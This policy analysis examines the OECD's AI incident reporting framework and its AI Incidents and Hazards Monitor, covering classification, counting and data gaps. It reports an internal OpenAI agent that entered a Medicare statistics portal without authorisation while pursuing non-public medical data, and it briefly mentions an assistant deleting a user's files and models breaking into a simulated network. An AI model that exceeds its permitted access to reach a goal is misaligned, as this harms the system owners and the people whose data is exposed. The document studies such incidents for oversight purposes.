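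The choice of mandatory items is also odd because submitters must grade the severity, which depends on a word the OECD left undefined, but can omit the date, which is usually a matter of fact.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released in November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to obtain non-public medical data from another Australian body.

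OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted data. The Australian government confirmed that the agent had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

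The agent fits the definition of an AI system, and its action was clearly an event, so the dispute is over whether it caused harm. Nobody's health suffered. The framework lists both health care and government administration as critical functions, but there is no report that the portal stopped working. A rights violation would be easy to argue if the agent had read personal records, but OpenAI says that, on the evidence it has, the agent did not.

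The remaining possibility is harm to property. Services Australia had to investigate and secure the portal, with analysts working overnight, and the breach embarrassed it in public. The OECD counts an organisation's financial and reputational losses as property harm, so the breach was an AI incident under the wording of the definition. A sceptic could fairly object that almost any security flaw would then qualify, because fixing one always takes somebody time, and that this was instead a hazard that could plausibly have exposed health records. Calling it an incident follows the text more closely, but it shows how broad the property category is.

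The evidence doesn't support calling the Medicare breach a serious incident. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems were potentially compromised, but a potential compromise is not yet a serious harm. "Serious hazard" is easier to defend, given what the agent had been looking for. The form allows more than one answer for severity, so a submitter could tick both "incident" and "serious hazard".

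| Mandatory item | Possible answer | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|
| Title | OpenAI agent accesses Medicare statistics portal without authorisation | Hardly |
| Description | An internal agent researching medical spending reached non-public files | Partly: the extent of access rests largely on OpenAI's review |
| Link to the AI system | Direct cause | Yes: developer error also fits, as the agent lacked the usual safeguards |
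| Submitter | OpenAI, Services Australia or an outside observer | No, but the account would vary with the submitter |
| Supporting material | OpenAI's email and the released documents | No |
| Severity | Incident | Yes: hazard and serious hazard are both arguable |
| Type of harm | Economic/property and reputational | Yes: it depends on counting clean-up costs and embarrassment |

Anyone submitting to the portal would also have to use "other" for a flaw in the system that an AI agent attacks, because none of the six links in the OECD's list covers it.

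A more important gap is that the framework has no field for the date of discovery or notification, only an optional one for the date of first known occurrence. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, had complained about how long OpenAI took to disclose the breach. The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. A submitter could complete all 29 fields and still leave out this delay, unless they mentioned it in the description or the space for additional information.

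### Duties, investigation and escalation

The delay points to gaps in the framework, which does not require anyone to report, set a deadline or make anyone responsible for checking reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which is aimed at US researchers and policymakers, lists several uses for incident information: preventing repeats, finding new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. The seven mandatory items could help with finding new risks. They are much less useful to an insurer, who needs to know how often a particular product fails, or to anyone comparing a product before and after a safety fix. Both need the system's name and version, and the date.

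EU law will require the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. OpenAI's 29-day delay would have exceeded the longest of these deadlines, although an internal research agent in Australia would probably fall outside the duty to report. Because the deadlines run from awareness, they also would not have counted the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

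Investigation is harder to arrange, because the company that caused an incident often holds most of the evidence. Under the AI Act, the provider investigates, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The 2026 amendment lets the AI Office inspect a company's premises, appoint independent experts and order the company to retain data. These powers cover the systems the Office supervises, which include many that providers build on their own general-purpose models. The OECD's form has optional fields for steps to reproduce an incident and for any action taken, but none for whether anyone has preserved the logs. In the Medicare case, Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability itself but relied on OpenAI to learn that the breach had happened.

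This also weakens an assumption behind voluntary reporting. Participants in the OECD's 2022 workshops expected most reports to come from people harmed by AI rather than from industry, and they worried that compulsory reporting would discourage companies from volunteering near misses. In this case, the company told the affected agency about the breach. If agents can enter systems without the owners noticing, victims' reports will miss many such cases, which strengthens the argument for requiring developers to report. The Commission has tried to make companies less reluctant by clarifying that a report on a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing.

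The EU has a fairly concrete threshold for international escalation. Its two-day deadline also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", broadly one that breaches EU law and harms people's collective interests across several member states. The closest OECD term is "disaster", which depends on whether a community can cope with its own resources. That test measures severity, not whether a second government needs to know. The Medicare breach concerned two governments because it involved a US company and an Australian agency, but the harm was fairly low, so a threshold based on disasters would not have alerted either government.

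The OECD answers most of this by saying that the framework defines a data format. Perset and colleagues present it as a complement to national rules, leave countries free to decide how to respond, and note that a reporting system may make more of the criteria mandatory. This is a good answer on deadlines and investigations, which need legal powers that the OECD lacks, but a poor one on dates and system names, because a data format specifies which fields a record must contain. If each country adds its own mandatory fields, the records will be harder to compare.

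Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test the framework in practice. The clearest sign that authorities are adopting it is the European Commission's guidance, which Latvijas Banka still lists as a draft and which aims to align EU incident monitoring with the framework "wherever possible". The alignment is incomplete. The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, such as temporary downtime. Under the OECD's definition, downtime that harms nobody is at most a hazard, but a facial recognition system that works perfectly can cause an incident if someone uses it to track people without their consent.

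## How the OECD's monitor finds and counts incidents

The OECD's reporting framework is voluntary, and for now the OECD takes its cases from the news instead. It launched the AI Incidents Monitor in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The Expert Group on AI Incidents started the project with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

In its launch post, the OECD said it built AIM because governments writing AI rules needed current evidence of which systems cause harm, and because the experts drafting a common reporting framework needed real cases to work with. A later overview page, the OECD's *AI Incidents*, calls AIM a "reality check" on the definitions and the framework.

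News was the obvious place to start because companies seldom publicise their own failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies reported fewer than 2% of them in their filings.

### From news story to database entry

The first version of AIM used traditional machine learning. Since November 2024 it has used language models, in a process that the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out:

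1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events that have tags such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition".
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem unrelated. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article in the event separately, this time from the article's own text. The most common label becomes the label of the event.
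4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles in different outlets, which AIM chooses by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. AIM finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

The third step can change an event's label. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event with three articles as an incident. They then label two of the three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard.

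The majority rule protects the database against one misread article, but it can also misclassify an event. One reliable article is enough to establish that somebody was hurt, even if two others discuss only the risk. The OECD's own definitions make that event an incident because harm occurred, but under the majority rule its classification depends partly on how newspapers framed the story. The OECD does not explain how it breaks a tie.

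The published method is also out of date in at least one respect. It has three categories, but AIM's explanations of entries from November 2026 also use "Complementary Information", apparently for an update on or response to an earlier incident, and "Beneficial Use", apparently for AI that only counters a harm from elsewhere. No newer description seems to be available, so it is unclear whether AIM still uses the three models named above, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

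AIM adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that articles about an incident often appear months or even years afterwards.

AIM's entry for the Medicare portal breach of June 2026, for example, is dated 10 November, when the news was that Australia would set up an AI regulator. AIM labelled the entry an incident because the breach had already happened. Counting incidents by entry date would therefore put this one in November.

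### How many entries there are

According to the OECD, AIM analyses about 1,000 AI events a day. The methodology page gives two figures for how many of them become entries, around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another.

The running total on the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) was about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was from 14 September 2026. It was about 18,935 by 10 November and about 19,533 by 1 December. That is 23 new entries a day in the first period and 28 in the second, so 10 a day is probably an older figure. The totals are only a rough guide, because the OECD has also been re-annotating entries from before November 2024.

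Most entries are incidents. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so about 63% were incidents.

The number of distinct harmful events is lower. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to check whether each AIM report from 2016 to early September 2026 described actual harm that an AI system had contributed to. They then merged duplicates, including any that matched cases in two older collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. This left 6,129 incidents from AIM, compared with 2,872 from the other two combined.

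If 63% of AIM's entries were still labelled as incidents by then, that was about 11,000 entries. The gap between 11,000 and 6,129 includes duplicates and cases the other collections already had, as well as wrong labels, so it is not an error rate. Even after this screening, AIM contributed more than twice as many incidents as the two older collections, which is a good argument for automated searching.

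But the raw count can be badly misleading for a narrow question. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Why the count can rise while the share falls

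In its February 2026 paper on trends, the OECD sorted AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It classified coverage of the themes as increasing, intermittent or declining. These patterns are based on each theme's share of coverage, so a "declining" theme may still be producing more stories than before. If privacy accounted for 20 of 100 entries one month and 30 of 300 in a later month, its share would halve even though the number of privacy stories rose by half.

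The same thing can happen to AIM's total. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events held steady. By September, the OECD stated on AIM's front page that the share had fallen. Suppose AIM analyses 500 AI events a day and 4% of them become entries, so it adds 20 entries a day. If the number of events then doubles to 1,000 and the share drops to 3%, AIM adds 30 entries a day.

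Neither figure measures how dangerous AI is. The share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' profits, even if the harm that AI systems do stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often each use causes harm.

They tried to separate the last two for chatbots and self-harm. By their estimate, US conversations in which a chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose much faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. Total harm therefore increased while harm per conversation fell by almost half. The estimate relies heavily on figures from OpenAI, which may not hold for other companies' chatbots, and the study's model gave this combination of trends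 a probability of only 59%.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a more general correction, using data from the AI Incident Database. The correction converts incident counts into rates based on measures of use, such as the miles self-driving cars drive in California. It also adjusts for the delay between an event and its report, and uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from spikes in public attention. The only adjustment in AIM's chart is to show entries as a percentage of AI events in the news.

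### Four entries from November 2026

AIM publishes a generated explanation with each label, so readers can check individual entries against the OECD definitions. Four entries from 9 and 10 November 2026 are worth checking closely.

The airline Qantas planned to cut 850 corporate jobs in Australia and outsource the work to Accenture in India, as part of a modernisation that included AI. AIM labelled this an incident on the grounds that the job losses violated labour rights. But redundancies don't in themselves break labour law, and the entry mentions no law that Qantas broke. The cuts also hadn't happened yet. The facts in the entry therefore don't support calling this an incident, though it was a hazard if lost wages count as economic harm and AI is one cause of the cuts.

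Microsoft was lobbying the US government against a proposed ban on Chinese optical transceivers, which are components of AI data centres. AIM labelled this a hazard, because a foreign power could misuse the parts to steal data or disrupt services. It should have labelled it "Unrelated", because a transceiver is not an AI system and would pose much the same risk in a data centre that ran no AI.

The forecast of job losses is harder to judge. The head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency warned that AI-driven automation could eliminate around 800,000 jobs over 15 years, although she expected new jobs in other sectors. AIM labelled this a hazard. The phrase "could plausibly lead to" is broad enough to include it, provided job losses count as a harm. But the entry identifies no particular AI system and the only event is a public statement, so the same reasoning would make nearly every pessimistic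 prediction about AI and work a hazard.

In the fourth case, the law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to do a routine edit, and it deleted a year's worth of his lecture notes and his syllabus. He got the files back. AIM labelled this an incident, which is defensible because an AI system malfunctioned and Baude temporarily lost his property. The OECD definition sets no minimum for a harm's severity or duration. A sceptic could call the case a near miss, and therefore a hazard, because the loss was not permanent.

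These four entries are not a fair sample of AIM's accuracy. Other entries from the same days are much clearer, such as one about the conviction of a man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. The OECD's account of its method does not include an error rate.

Of the 20 newest entries in the 10 November list, AIM labelled 13 as incidents and seven as hazards. All seven hazards were warnings, forecasts or stories about government policy, and none was a near miss. AIM's summary of one hazard, about cybercrime in Hyderabad, describes significant financial fraud, but its explanation states that no harm has occurred. The sample is small, but it suggests that the hazard count depends heavily on what officials and companies tell journalists about AI.

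The merging step also sometimes splits one story into two entries or combines separate events into one. On 12 September, AIM created two entries for what looks like the same news, a call by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow down AI development. It labelled both entries as hazards, although they reported a call for caution. On 1 December, the OECD listed a cyberattack on Canadian government networks as an incident. A second entry that day combined Canadian cyberattacks with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in the UK. AIM labelled this entry an incident too, and its explanation treats the test as realised harm.

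### Comparison with the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database relies more on people than AIM does. Contributors submit articles and other documents, and editors review them before adding anything. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, the database had 1,460 incidents, about a tenth of AIM's total. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) surveyed 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026. AIM adds that many entries in four or five days at its late-2026 pace.

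The smaller database did better on the chatbot question. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests and three were composite stories. AIM's 77 matches contained only three individual cases, although the comparison is slightly uneven because the AIM cases did not include suicidal thoughts alone.

Human review doesn't make the AI Incident Database's counts a better measure of how often incidents occur. The database depends on fairly few people, with 123 named contributors accounting for 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Its roundup for May to July 2026 describes how reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led an editor to search local coverage more closely and then work backwards in time (AI Incident Database, 2026). This produced a cluster of Kosovo incidents, which the editor warned readers not to interpret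 as a measure of how often harm occurred there.

The AI Incident Database depends on what its contributors and editors look for, while AIM depends on what newsrooms cover. A researcher who needs well-checked cases should probably start with the AI Incident Database, and one who wants a wide first search should start with AIM and then remove the duplicates.

### Does AIM only measure media attention?

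On AIM's front page, the OECD describes it as an "automated media discourse monitor" and still labels it "Beta", three years after the launch. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the news reports, that entries may contain errors and omissions, and that nobody should present the information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

But the OECD has not been consistent about this. On its *AI Incidents* page, it acknowledges that incidents reported in the media are probably a small subset of all AI incidents, but then says the existing data show "an exponential increase in AI incidents". We can't infer such an increase from news counts without some correction for the growth in AI use and in media coverage of AI.

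Mengesha and colleagues argue that because so many harms go unreported, even a database that counts some incidents more than once is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That is plausible for the total, but a search for a narrow category can return far more raw matches than there are distinct cases in the database, as their own chatbot search did.

The bigger problem is harm that the news never reports. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system. AIM would have no entry for it, however well its language models worked.

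### Submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions

Other sources could fill some of this gap. The OECD says it is developing an open submission process based on the common reporting framework, and it lists court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities among its "next steps". There is no sign that it has added any of these. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) noted that AIM did not accept open submissions, unlike the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. In late September 2026, AIM's search filters included country, industry and type of harm, but not submissions, rulings or regulators' decisions.

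Lawsuits appear in AIM only through news reports. On 1 December 2026 it listed a case in which parents from eight US states accused Google of harming pupils by putting its Gemini models into school software. AIM labelled this an incident, although according to its explanation the harm may only be "alleged". A link to the eventual ruling would let the OECD confirm or correct such an entry. Submissions would help more with the credit-scoring example, because a rejected applicant could report the system without first interesting a journalist. The applicant would still have to know or suspect that an algorithm had made the decision.
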